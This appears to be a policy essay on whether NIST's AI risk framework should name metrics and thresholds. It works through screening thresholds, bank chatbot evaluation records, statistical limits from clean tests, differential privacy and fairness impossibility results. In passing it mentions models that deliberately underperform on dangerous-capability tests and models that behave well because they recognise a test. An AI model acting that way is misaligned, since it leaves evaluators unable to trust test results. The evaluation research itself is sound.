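Probably the best argument for leaving thresholds out of the framework is that nobody can derive them from data alone. In the earlier example of a system that looks for cancer in MRI scans, the Bipartisan Policy Center pointed out that every decision-making process involves deciding whether to prioritise reducing false alarms or missed tumours.

Suppose the system gives each scan a probability p of cancer, and these probabilities are well calibrated, so that about 10% of the scans it rates at 10% show cancer. Suppose a missed tumour is k times as bad as a false alarm. If the hospital flags a scan for further tests, the expected harm is 1 − p, the chance that the patient is healthy. If it doesn't flag the scan, the expected harm is kp. It should therefore flag the scan when 1 − p < kp, or equivalently when p > 1/(1 + k).

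If a missed tumour is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Two hospitals could therefore use the same system, agree about every probability, and still set thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. Evidence about survival rates and the side effects of biopsies would help them choose this ratio, but they would still have to decide how much anxiety and unnecessary treatment to accept to find one more tumour.

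NIST has no obvious mandate to make that decision for every hospital. NIST itself says that measurement can show how large trade-offs are, but that how to resolve them depends on the values involved. A legislature or a medical regulator has a better claim to set k than an agency that specialises in measurement.

However, an organisation that never discusses k still ends up using one. A developer that maximises the percentage of correct diagnoses treats both errors as equally bad. Then k is 1 and the threshold is 50%, so the hospital would send home a patient with a 40% chance of cancer. Few people would defend that choice if they saw it written down. The bank with a limit of 20 requests for a human has also made a value judgement, because it gives no weight to customers who pay a wrong overdraft fee without complaining.

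NIST could avoid most of this problem by naming metrics without thresholds. For the cancer system, it could ask for the false alarm rate and the missed tumour rate separately, and leave the hospital or its regulator to choose the balance between them and publish the value of k behind it. This would fit NIST's advice that organisations should resolve trade-offs transparently and justifiably. Choosing the metrics would still involve value judgements, since a list that omitted patients' anxiety would give it no weight, but readers could at least see the omission.

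Organisations may also want more help with setting their own limits. NIST says in both the second draft and the final version that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where the challenges of specifying risk tolerance are unresolved. Avanade's McClean thought this seemed to imply that organisations without an established tolerance might not benefit from the framework. He asked for simple guidance on setting a tolerance that organisations could revisit as they used the framework.

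### What companies asked for

The software company BlackBerry (2021) told NIST that it strongly supported "a catalog of outcomes and approaches" over "one-size-fits-all requirements". It argued that the relevance of characteristics such as privacy and explainability varies significantly with a system's purpose, data and effects. It also wanted organisations to match their risk management effort to the possible impact of their systems. NIST had already proposed this approach, so BlackBerry's endorsement shows that at least one company liked it but adds little independent evidence for it.

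BlackBerry's catalogue could still suggest metrics for each type of AI system without requiring anyone to use them. The company asked NIST to organise the catalogue by type of system, perhaps using a classification from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. That classification sorts systems by their context, data and input, model, and task and output. BlackBerry also asked NIST to clarify what it meant by a catalogue.

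Cost is a more practical reason for flexibility. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), an online excerpt from the framework, small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges from large ones, depending on their capabilities and resources. A firm of ten people that uses AI to sort support emails might spend more on testing robustness and explainability than it could lose through a misfiled email. Although a list of metrics would be voluntary, the firm's customers might still expect it to complete every test.

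But choosing metrics also costs money. The same firm may have no statistician, and following a short default list would probably cost it less than comparing dozens of fairness metrics. BlackBerry itself named the lack of effective, flexible guidelines and tools among the greatest challenges in managing AI risks. A default list that let firms skip irrelevant items would meet part of that need, especially if it exempted low-risk uses.

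ITI combined a similar preference for flexibility with a request for more guidance. It told NIST that "not every measure of risk is meaningful" and that the limits of measurement could lead people to overlook some harms. It also argued that missing data should not justify halting all use of a technology. ITI's members build and sell AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in that position. Yet ITI complained that the second draft still lacked criteria for evaluating risk, which it had requested throughout the framework's development. It wanted a method, with illustrative examples, to help organisations set their own thresholds, and did not want NIST to label particular uses or whole sectors as high-risk. If the criteria did not fit in the framework, ITI urged NIST to develop them with stakeholders in a separate process.

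## The case for standardising how metrics are justified and reported

ITI wanted criteria for evaluating risk but also wanted organisations to set their own thresholds. Under an intermediate approach that combines these wishes, organisations would choose their own metrics, but NIST would specify what they have to show about any metric they report: the concept it measures, the procedure, the assumptions, the uncertainty, the evidence that it is valid, and its known gaps. Specific metrics and acceptable values would go into profiles and test standards, which are easier to revise than the framework.

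A bank that claimed to follow such a framework could still count requests for a human, but it would have to explain how that count relates to harm and give evidence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly proposes a common structure for describing tests of what AI models can do, to make them easier to compare "without imposing new taxonomies or rigid formats".

### What evaluators should report

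NIST has already drafted guidance of this kind for automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs a benchmark on a language model and scores the answers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's notice announcing the draft, divides the draft's voluntary practices into three groups: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

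Canada's industry ministry, ISED, gives a more general list, which it describes as consistent with NIST's draft. According to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, evaluators should at a minimum report:

- why they ran the test, and which uses of the system it applies to;
- what they measured and how, including why they chose the metric;
- which version of the system they tested, and with what settings;
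- the uncertainty in the result, and other limits on how to interpret it;
- any conflicts of interest.

ISED illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. Evaluators should also state how they calculated the interval, because methods differ. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that an explicit statistical model could estimate uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods.

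Civil-rights groups commended NIST's draft in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance* (2026) and wanted NIST to strengthen and expand it. International guidance also focuses on automated tests. NAAIMES, a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But the document (NAAIMES, 2026) doesn't cover how evaluators should build their own tests or interpret the results, and a bank that invents a metric for its chatbot needs help with both.

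### A worked example

The table below is a one-page record that a bank might write for its chatbot's rate of harmful advice. The bank and its figures are invented.

| Item | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to keep the chatbot running in December |
| System | Version 4.2, with November's instructions and fee tables |
| Concept | Harmful advice: an answer that would cost a customer at least $10 if the customer followed it |
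| Procedure | Draw 2,000 answers at random from November's 150,000. Two reviewers check each one against the bank's rules, and a third settles disagreements |
| Result | 12 harmful answers, or 0.6% |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval from 0.34% to 1.05% (Wilson method), for sampling error only |
| Assumptions | December's questions will resemble November's |
| Evidence of validity | The bank mixed in 40 old answers that had led to refunds. The reviewers marked 31 of them as harmful |
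| Known gaps | Losses under $10, distress, and the size of each loss |
| Threshold | Withdraw the chatbot if the estimated rate exceeds 1%. The head of customer service chose this limit |
| Conflicts of interest | The reviewers work for the bank, and nobody outside has repeated the test |

A reader could use this record to challenge the bank. At 5,000 answers a day, a rate of 0.6% means 30 harmful answers a day, with a confidence interval of about 17 to 52. The reviewers also missed 9 of the 40 known cases. If they miss the same share of all harmful answers and never flag a harmless one, the best estimate of the true rate is 0.6% ÷ 0.775, or about 0.77%, which is about 39 harmful answers a day.

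The 1% threshold is also open to challenge. The bank keeps the chatbot because the estimate of 0.6% is below the threshold, but it would have had to withdraw the chatbot if it had used the top of the interval, 1.05%. The bank also recorded no reason for choosing 1%, which would allow 50 pieces of harmful advice a day. Under a strict version of the rule, this entry would go back to the bank.

The bank that counts requests for a human would find the same form harder to complete, because under "evidence of validity" it would have to either write "none" or check whether the count rises when the chatbot gives more wrong answers.

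Some details should stay private. ISED recommends withholding part of a benchmark because developers may otherwise train later models on the published questions, making the test useless. The bank would also have to keep its customers' conversations confidential, though it could show them to an auditor.

### NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft

A record like this describes a metric that an organisation has already chosen. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for choosing one (NIST AI 200-2). NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes the method as a way for organisations to develop assessments "customized to their needs".

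Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the method's four stages. In "articulate and organize", an organisation works out its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. In "define and construct", it would decide what to measure and build the tests, which it would run in "apply and measure". In "synthesize and interrogate", it interprets the results to support a decision.

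The resulting assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, tests a system through a set of "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST constructs one example in the draft and gives practical guidance on running an assessment.

For a bank's chatbot, one Block might be harmful advice about fees. An Event might be a week in which staff pose as customers, and a Tool might be software that searches transcripts for misstated fees. If the Event and the Tool both produced data on that Block, the bank could check whether the results agreed. This would fit NIST's advice, as Marks reports it, to combine several kinds of evaluation rather than rely only on benchmarks.

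The draft leaves almost every substantive choice to the user. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents it as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". Two banks could follow all four stages carefully and still end up with different metrics, the first with an error rate and the second with a count of requests for a human. The method would make it more likely that someone at the second bank asked what the count was for, but it would not make the banks' results comparable.

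Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, thinks this flexibility is part of the draft's value and warns compliance departments against standardising it away. In his experience, organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. But he would want answers to four questions before relying on any result: what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it did not test. These questions are close to the entries in the bank's record. So it seems possible to standardise the questions without standardising the tests, although a bank could still give poor answers.

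NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026. It asked about the method's flexibility and scope, and invited responses from people who run tests and people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists. It said it may release the comments.

### Profiles and test standards as the place for metrics

Under the intermediate view, somebody also writes specific metrics into profiles. A profile narrows a general statement such as MEASURE 1.1, NIST's outcome on selecting approaches and metrics, which a bank, a hospital and an AI developer could all satisfy in completely different ways.

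*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts this outcome for developers of large models that have many uses. It sets two minimum expectations under MEASURE 1.1. Developers should use red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, to look for dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities as part of extensive interaction with the model. They should also track important risks that they cannot yet measure.

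An auditor can check whether a developer used a red team much more easily than whether it selected suitable "approaches". But this step specifies a method, not a metric or a value, so a developer could meet it by hiring three people for a week or fifty for a year. A more specific profile for bank chatbots might recommend reporting the rate of harmful advice, using the $10 definition, in at least 2,000 randomly chosen answers.

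Profiles and test guidance also seem to change faster than the framework. Barrett and colleagues published version 1.0 of their profile in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. Version 1.1 added actions from NIST's generative AI profile, then only six months old, and expanded the material on models that deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous capabilities. NIST released several documents on AI testing in 2026. The latest, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November, is a draft on measuring uplift, roughly how much AI improves what people can do. NIST (2026) did not release a draft of version 2.0 of the main framework, renamed the SI Risk Management Framework, until 9 December 2026.

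*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) recommends a similar division. It puts standard metrics and software tools in a separate layer from the assessment procedures they serve, and expects people to update the tools continuously. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, also supports some separation. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it told NIST that advanced general-purpose AI needs its own detailed guidance.

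However, the more specific documents may never become specific enough. In its outline for a standard on AI testing, NIST said it did not expect to prescribe methods, because they were changing too quickly. It planned to pass its draft to standards bodies and did not expect to maintain it afterwards. If the framework leaves metrics to the standard, and the standard leaves them to each organisation, organisations will still choose their own metrics freely, but with more paperwork. Supporters of the intermediate view therefore need to say who will write the missing profiles and by when.

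### Grading the organisation instead

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute asked NIST in their 2021 *Comments on NIST AI RMF RFI* to consider "Maturity Model-like" criteria, which they thought would allow consistent qualitative measurement. A maturity model grades how well developed an organisation's practices are, usually on a scale of levels. For accountability, they proposed checking whether an organisation has a documented governance structure that assigns responsibility by role. They also suggested checking for a written statement of how much risk the organisation will accept.

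The same idea could apply to metrics. A bank might be at level 1 if it reports a number, level 2 if it documents the procedure, level 3 if it adds uncertainty and evidence of validity, and level 4 if an outsider has repeated the measurement. The bank in the worked example would be at level 3. These levels would work for very different systems, which appealed to the Carnegie Mellon group. They noted that developers of systems that detect objects in images usually report mean average precision instead of accuracy, so they wanted NIST to describe trustworthiness more abstractly.

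The obvious weakness is that a bank could reach level 4 with a dangerous chatbot if it measured the danger well. Customers could use a maturity level to judge how far to trust a bank's figures, but they would still have to read the figures. The level would be most useful to an insurer or buyer deciding whose test results to check first.

### Comparability and cost

People who want named metrics can object that even with full disclosure, organisations can choose metrics that can't be compared. Suppose another bank defines harmful advice as an answer that would cost a customer at least $100, and finds 4 cases in 2,000, or 0.2%. Its chatbot looks three times as safe as that of the bank with 0.6%. But if only 4 of the 0.6% bank's 12 harmful answers would have cost $100 or more, the two chatbots did equally well. A customer could not tell this from the two banks' records, even if both were complete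 and honest.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who established CAISI at NIST and now runs an AI company, goes beyond disclosure and calls for public, standardised testing tools and consistent checks against public safety benchmarks. A partial reply is that the record could require counts at several fixed cut-offs, such as $10, $100 and $1,000. That would solve the problem in this case, but only by standardising part of the metric.

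A bank could also try ten metrics and write an excellent record for the one with the best results. To prevent this, the rule would have to require organisations to complete everything in the record except the results before testing, and to list every metric they tried. An auditor could check the dates, though in a voluntary scheme some organisations would have no auditor.

People who favour free choice are more likely to object to the time required. If each reviewer spends two minutes on an answer, two reviewers need about 133 hours between them to check 2,000 answers. Running a shared set of 1,000 questions with automatic scoring might take an afternoon. Most of the 133 hours go into measurement, not the form, but a firm of ten people may have no time for either. Organisations in some sectors already face long lists of requirements. The US Treasury's AI risk framework for financial services,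 released in February 2026, contains 230 control objectives, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

For banks, the extra paperwork may be modest. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, including in customer service. The framework has sections on testing, performance monitoring and documentation, so a bank would probably need much of the same information already. For other organisations, ISED says disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk, so the firm that sorts support emails might need to write only a few lines.

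A shared metric could also reduce paperwork. If a profile named a default metric, the profile's writers could complete most of the record once, including the concept being measured, the procedure and the general evidence of validity. A firm that used the default would add its system version, its results and any reason the general evidence might not apply to its customers. A firm that preferred its own metric would have to write the whole record, which would encourage it to use the default unless its product needed something else.

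## What a mathematical guarantee covers and what it leaves out

If a profile named a default metric, its writers would have to justify it for every organisation that used it. A mathematical justification, whether a precise definition, a derivation or a proved guarantee, establishes only what follows from its assumptions, though it seems the hardest kind to dispute. Someone still has to check whether those assumptions hold in use and decide which values of the metric are acceptable.

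### Precise definitions

A bank that reports "2% wrong answers" could mean 2% of the questions in its test or 2% of all similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of its report AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions.

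Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have different uncertainties. If the bank asks its chatbot the same 1,000 questions 100 times, it will know the benchmark accuracy almost exactly. It will still be unsure of the generalized accuracy, because another 1,000 questions might have been harder. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Customers mostly ask questions that were not in the test, so they usually need the generalized figure.

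Evaluators also have to decide whether to count unsafe responses or the prompts that produce them, since a language model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested a Qwen model on several thousand safety prompts. The share of unsafe responses was almost the same with 5 attempts per prompt (7.50%) as with 150 (7.54%), but the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. A developer's count of "failed prompts" is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts per prompt.

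Published safety reports sometimes leave the share of harmful responses unclear. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, having sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Users receive responses, so they would want to know what share of the 1,640 was harmful. If the other 324 prompts produced no harmful responses, that share could be anywhere from 0.24% (one harmful response for each of the four prompts) to 1.2% (all five).

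Even a perfectly precise definition does not make a number worth computing, as the daily count of requests for a human shows.

### An upper limit from a clean test

Suppose a bank tests its chatbot on n questions and finds no harmful answers. It can't conclude that the chatbot never gives one, but it can derive an upper limit on how often that happens. Assume that each answer has the same probability p of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance of a clean test is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

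(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

A clean test of 1,000 questions therefore supports a limit of 0.3%. At 5,000 answers a day, that would still allow 15 harmful answers daily. To support a limit of one in a million, the bank would need about 3 million clean answers. That is 600 days of its traffic, and checking them at two minutes each would take one reviewer 100,000 hours.

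The "95%" means that if the true rate were 0.3% or higher, at most 5% of such tests would come out clean. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%, because that chance also depends on what the bank had reason to believe before the test.

The result is also an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that nobody had in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make some side effects look more common than they are. If none of the 300 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the limit is 1% even if the drug never causes it.

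A clean test can be strong evidence against common failures. Kaur calculates the odds for AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark of 520 harmful requests. A model that responded harmfully to 1% of such requests would get through the whole benchmark without a harmful response only 0.5% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, it would do so 59% of the time, so a clean result is very weak evidence against a rate that low.

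The usual formula for error bars can mislead on small tests. It relies on the central limit theorem and uses the standard error √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the standard error is zero and the error bar has no width. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 instead, where p is the true error rate, gives an upper limit of 14% at 95% confidence. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. One of its examples is a 20-question benchmark in which AI agents spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter.

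### Tests that are not independent

The 3/n rule also fails if the questions are too similar. Suppose the bank wrote its 1,000 questions by wording 50 questions in 20 ways each. If the chatbot correctly explains the overdraft fee once, it will probably do so for the other 19 wordings. The test then has far fewer than 1,000 separate chances to find a failure.

A standard correction divides the number of questions by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 questions are then equivalent to about 149 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to 3/149, or about 2%.

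Kaur calls this shortcut a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each group of questions its own failure rate and describes how those rates vary. With the same figures, this model gives a limit of about 1%. The two limits differ by a factor of two, but both are several times higher than 0.3%. In the extreme case where all 20 wordings always succeed or fail together, the bank has only 50 independent trials, and the limit is about 6%.

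The bank can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because it can't see whether failures cluster. It would have to estimate ρ from an earlier version of the chatbot that did fail, borrow a value from similar tests, or guess. Its limit could be 0.3%, 1% or 6%, depending on the value of ρ it uses.

Dependence also matters when a test does find errors. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing AI evaluations, reports, citing Miller (2024), that standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same question can be over three times as large as the ones people typically report. A gap between two models that looks convincing with the smaller error bars could easily be noise.

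NIST's report on statistical models addresses some of this. It recommends that evaluators adopt an explicit statistical model of how their data arose and disclose its assumptions, and it demonstrates one option, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and difficulty varies randomly across questions. Evaluators can then separate variation between questions from inconsistency in the AI model's answers to the same question.

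In an example NIST gives from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, a set of AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. Compared with the logic task, the models' results on the table task varied less when a question was repeated but more from one question to another. An evaluator who wants a more precise score should therefore probably add new questions to the table task and repeat the existing questions in the logic task more often.

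The extra precision of these models requires more assumptions about the data than a simple average does. NIST says there are some ways to check those assumptions with the models. An evaluator who skipped the checks could end up with a narrower interval that is wrong.

No model of the test data can fix a test that contains the wrong questions. If the chatbot mishandles every question in Spanish and the bank tests it only in English, it could pass 3 million independent questions and still fail every customer who asks in Spanish. Kaur states more generally that a clean test puts no upper limit on harm in real use unless a further assumption links the test questions to the real ones.

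Kaur also checked how plausible that link is for AdvBench and HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. Their prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 queries from real users. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those queries came from ordinary use and the benchmarks are supposed to resemble attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

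### Very rare failures

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before chatbots. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

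They asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a system could conclude after watching it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has a 50% chance of lasting another t₀ hours. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure, engineers would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. If they test for 1,000 hours and claim a million, nearly all of their confidence must come from what they believed before the test.

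In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for its first failure is about 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If such a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait with one copy falls to 16 days.

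AI developers are often closer to that exception than aircraft engineers are. They can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, so a large company could probably generate 3 million answers easily. Checking the answers is harder. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster and cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible, and that other doubts then became more important, such as whether the software that runs the test and judges the results is completely trustworthy.

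In the worked record for the bank's chatbot, the bank's reviewers missed 9 of 40 answers that were known to be harmful. If an automatic scorer missed the same share, the limit supported by 3 million apparently clean answers would rise only slightly, from 1 harmful answer per million to 1.3. But if the scorer could not recognise a certain kind of harm at all, such as advice that is correct but illegal in one state, the test would put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

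Littlewood and Strigini warned that repairing software can introduce a new fault, so engineers can be confident in the repaired version only after that version has run for a long time. If the bank changes its chatbot every month, it will never collect 600 days of evidence about any one version. It could count results from older versions only if it assumed the updates made nothing worse.

The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and how much someone is willing to spend. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that people cite their earlier paper for fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, that it did not contain.

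Better tests can also replace some larger ones. Kaur considers a red team that would elicit harm from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it attacks a model and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. To provide the same evidence, a fixed benchmark distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts, none of which produced harm. However, someone has to measure the 90% on models already known to be unsafe, and the 10% is even harder to measure. The 90% would also be too optimistic if a model behaved well because it recognised the test.

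Even with good estimates of these numbers, a developer has to decide how much evidence is enough. Kaur derives the amount from two inputs: the odds before the test that the model is unsafe, and how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. With even odds and a ratio of 100, a developer would need 915 clean prompts to choose between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, and 92,097 to choose between 0.01% and 0.005%. The ratio of 100 is a value judgement, like the hospital's about how much worse a missed tumour is than a false alarm.

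### Differential privacy

Suppose the bank wants to publish how many customers missed a loan payment after following its chatbot's advice. If someone already knows which of the other customers are in that count, the exact number will reveal whether Alice is too. The bank can make this much harder by adding random noise to the count.

Differential privacy makes this protection precise. A procedure M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results S,

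P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Alice's data can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, whether that result is a published count or a trained AI model. A common looser version allows the probability to exceed this limit by up to a small amount δ (delta).

The proof is short for a count. The bank draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, so the probability density of a result at distance x from the true count is proportional to e^(−εx). Adding or removing Alice changes the true count, and therefore its distance from any given result, by at most 1. This changes the density by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the published count will be within about 3 of the true count 95% of the time. Lowering ε to 0.1 gives Alice more protection but widens that margin to about 30.

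The guarantee weakens quickly as ε increases. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 0.1% chance that Alice missed a payment. After seeing a result published with ε = 1, the outsider's estimate could rise to at most 0.27%. With ε = 10, the limit is 96%. These are worst cases, and a typical result would reveal less. The theorem holds for both values, so a company could honestly call either system "differentially private".

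NIST's December 2023 draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) warns that two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if they have different values of δ or different units of privacy. The unit of privacy is what the guarantee protects, such as one transaction or everything about one customer. If the bank protects each transaction with ε = 1, a customer with ten transactions has a weaker combined guarantee of ε = 10. The factor for that customer is about 22,000 (e^10), although the bank can truthfully advertise an ε of 1.

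The theorem also covers only the results that the bank deliberately releases. The draft presents differential privacy as a pyramid, with ε at the top, algorithms and their correctness in the middle, and data collection and security at the bottom (Nextgov, *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy*, 2023). If hackers steal the raw data, according to Near and Darais, the breach "will completely nullify" the guarantee. Similarly, if the bank trained its chatbot with differential privacy and then let it look up account records while answering, the guarantee would cover the training data but not the records.

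Differential privacy leaves out some harms even when it works as intended. It promises that any privacy harm from an analysis could have happened even if a person had not contributed their data. If a bank learns from its noisy statistics that people in Alice's district often miss payments and charges everyone there more, Alice pays more whether or not her data was included. She might reasonably feel that the bank had used private information against her.

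When NIST released the final version in March 2025, co-author Gary Howarth said that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness" and that organisations must decide this every time they use the method. NIST's AI framework leaves thresholds to organisations in much the same way. But Near and Darais wrote in the draft that a future standard for differential privacy should prescribe parameter settings or solutions for the hazards they describe, so that systems could be certified. Differential privacy is one of the more promising areas for setting specific values, because ε has the same mathematical meaning in every system once a standard has fixed δ and the unit of privacy.

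### Fairness metrics that conflict

Mathematicians can also prove that no system will satisfy several metrics at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan did this for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from two groups by their risk of default. It might want the scores to meet three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% default, whichever group they belong to;
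- the people who default have the same average score in both groups;
- the people who repay have the same average score in both groups.

Each condition seems reasonable, but Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no score can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups default at the same rate.

Chouldechova found a related result for yes-or-no decisions while studying tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). In the bank's case, let b be the base rate, the share of a group that defaults. The predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged applicants who default. The miss rate, FNR, is the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who would repay but whom it flags anyway. Then

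FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting the people in each group. Suppose the model has a predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups, but half of group A defaults and only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters the model flags (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| People flagged who would repay (20% of all flagged) | 100 | 40 |
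| People who would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A creditworthy applicant from group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one from group B, even though a flag is equally accurate in both groups. The bank can't remove this gap by adjusting the model while keeping the predictive value and miss rate equal across groups. If it lowered group A's false-positive rate to 5% and kept the predictive value at 0.8, it could flag only 125 people in group A, 25 of them wrongly. It would then miss 400 of group A's 500 defaulters, or 80%, compared with 20% in group B.

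This bank's model would pass if NIST named equal predictive value as its fairness metric, but fail if NIST named equal false-positive rates. By naming only one, NIST would be deciding which people's errors matter most, and the proof doesn't show which to choose. A rejected applicant who would have repaid probably cares most about the false-positive rate, whereas a loan officer who has to act on a flag cares about its predictive value. The Bipartisan Policy Center had this kind of conflict in mind when it asked NIST to advise on fairness metrics for each context. Piorkowski and colleagues add that many fairness metrics have specific constraints on where they apply.

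The conflict is severe only when base rates differ a lot and predictions are far from perfect. If the base rates were 20% and 22%, with everything else unchanged, the false-positive rates would be 5% and 5.6%, a gap few people would object to. The theorems take the recorded outcomes as given. If group A defaults more often because the bank charges it higher interest, Chouldechova's equation still holds exactly, but the bank is partly responsible for the group's higher base rate.

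The impossibility results are therefore a strong argument against a single official fairness metric, but not against shared reporting. NIST could ask for four counts for each group: defaulters who were flagged, defaulters who were not, people who repaid and were flagged, and people who repaid and were not. Anyone could then calculate all of Chouldechova's quantities and argue about which one should be equal across groups. A lender would have some trouble producing these counts because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

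### What to require alongside a proof

Littlewood and Strigini described the general limitation in 1993, when they considered whether proofs could replace testing that would take too long. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and the real product may differ from that description. Structural engineers can allow for such differences with a safety margin, such as making a beam stronger than the calculation requires. Software has no obvious equivalent, because a tiny change in the input can make a correct result completely wrong. Proofs can also contain mistakes. Computer checking has made this much less of a concern, but it doesn't make the description more accurate.

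The same division applies to the bank's numbers:

| Result | What someone has to check | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3/n harmful answers after a clean test | Whether the questions are independent and resemble real ones, and whether the scorer recognises harm | The acceptable rate of harmful answers |
| A privacy limit of e^ε | Whether the software adds the noise correctly and the raw data is secure | ε, δ and the unit of privacy |
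| Unequal false-positive rates | Whether the recorded outcomes are accurate | Which errors to equalise |

If NIST wants mathematically justified metrics, it could ask for the entries in both columns with every result. The bank's record already has room for most of them. For a clean test, the bank would only have to add the number of questions that were rewordings of each other and the correlation it assumed.

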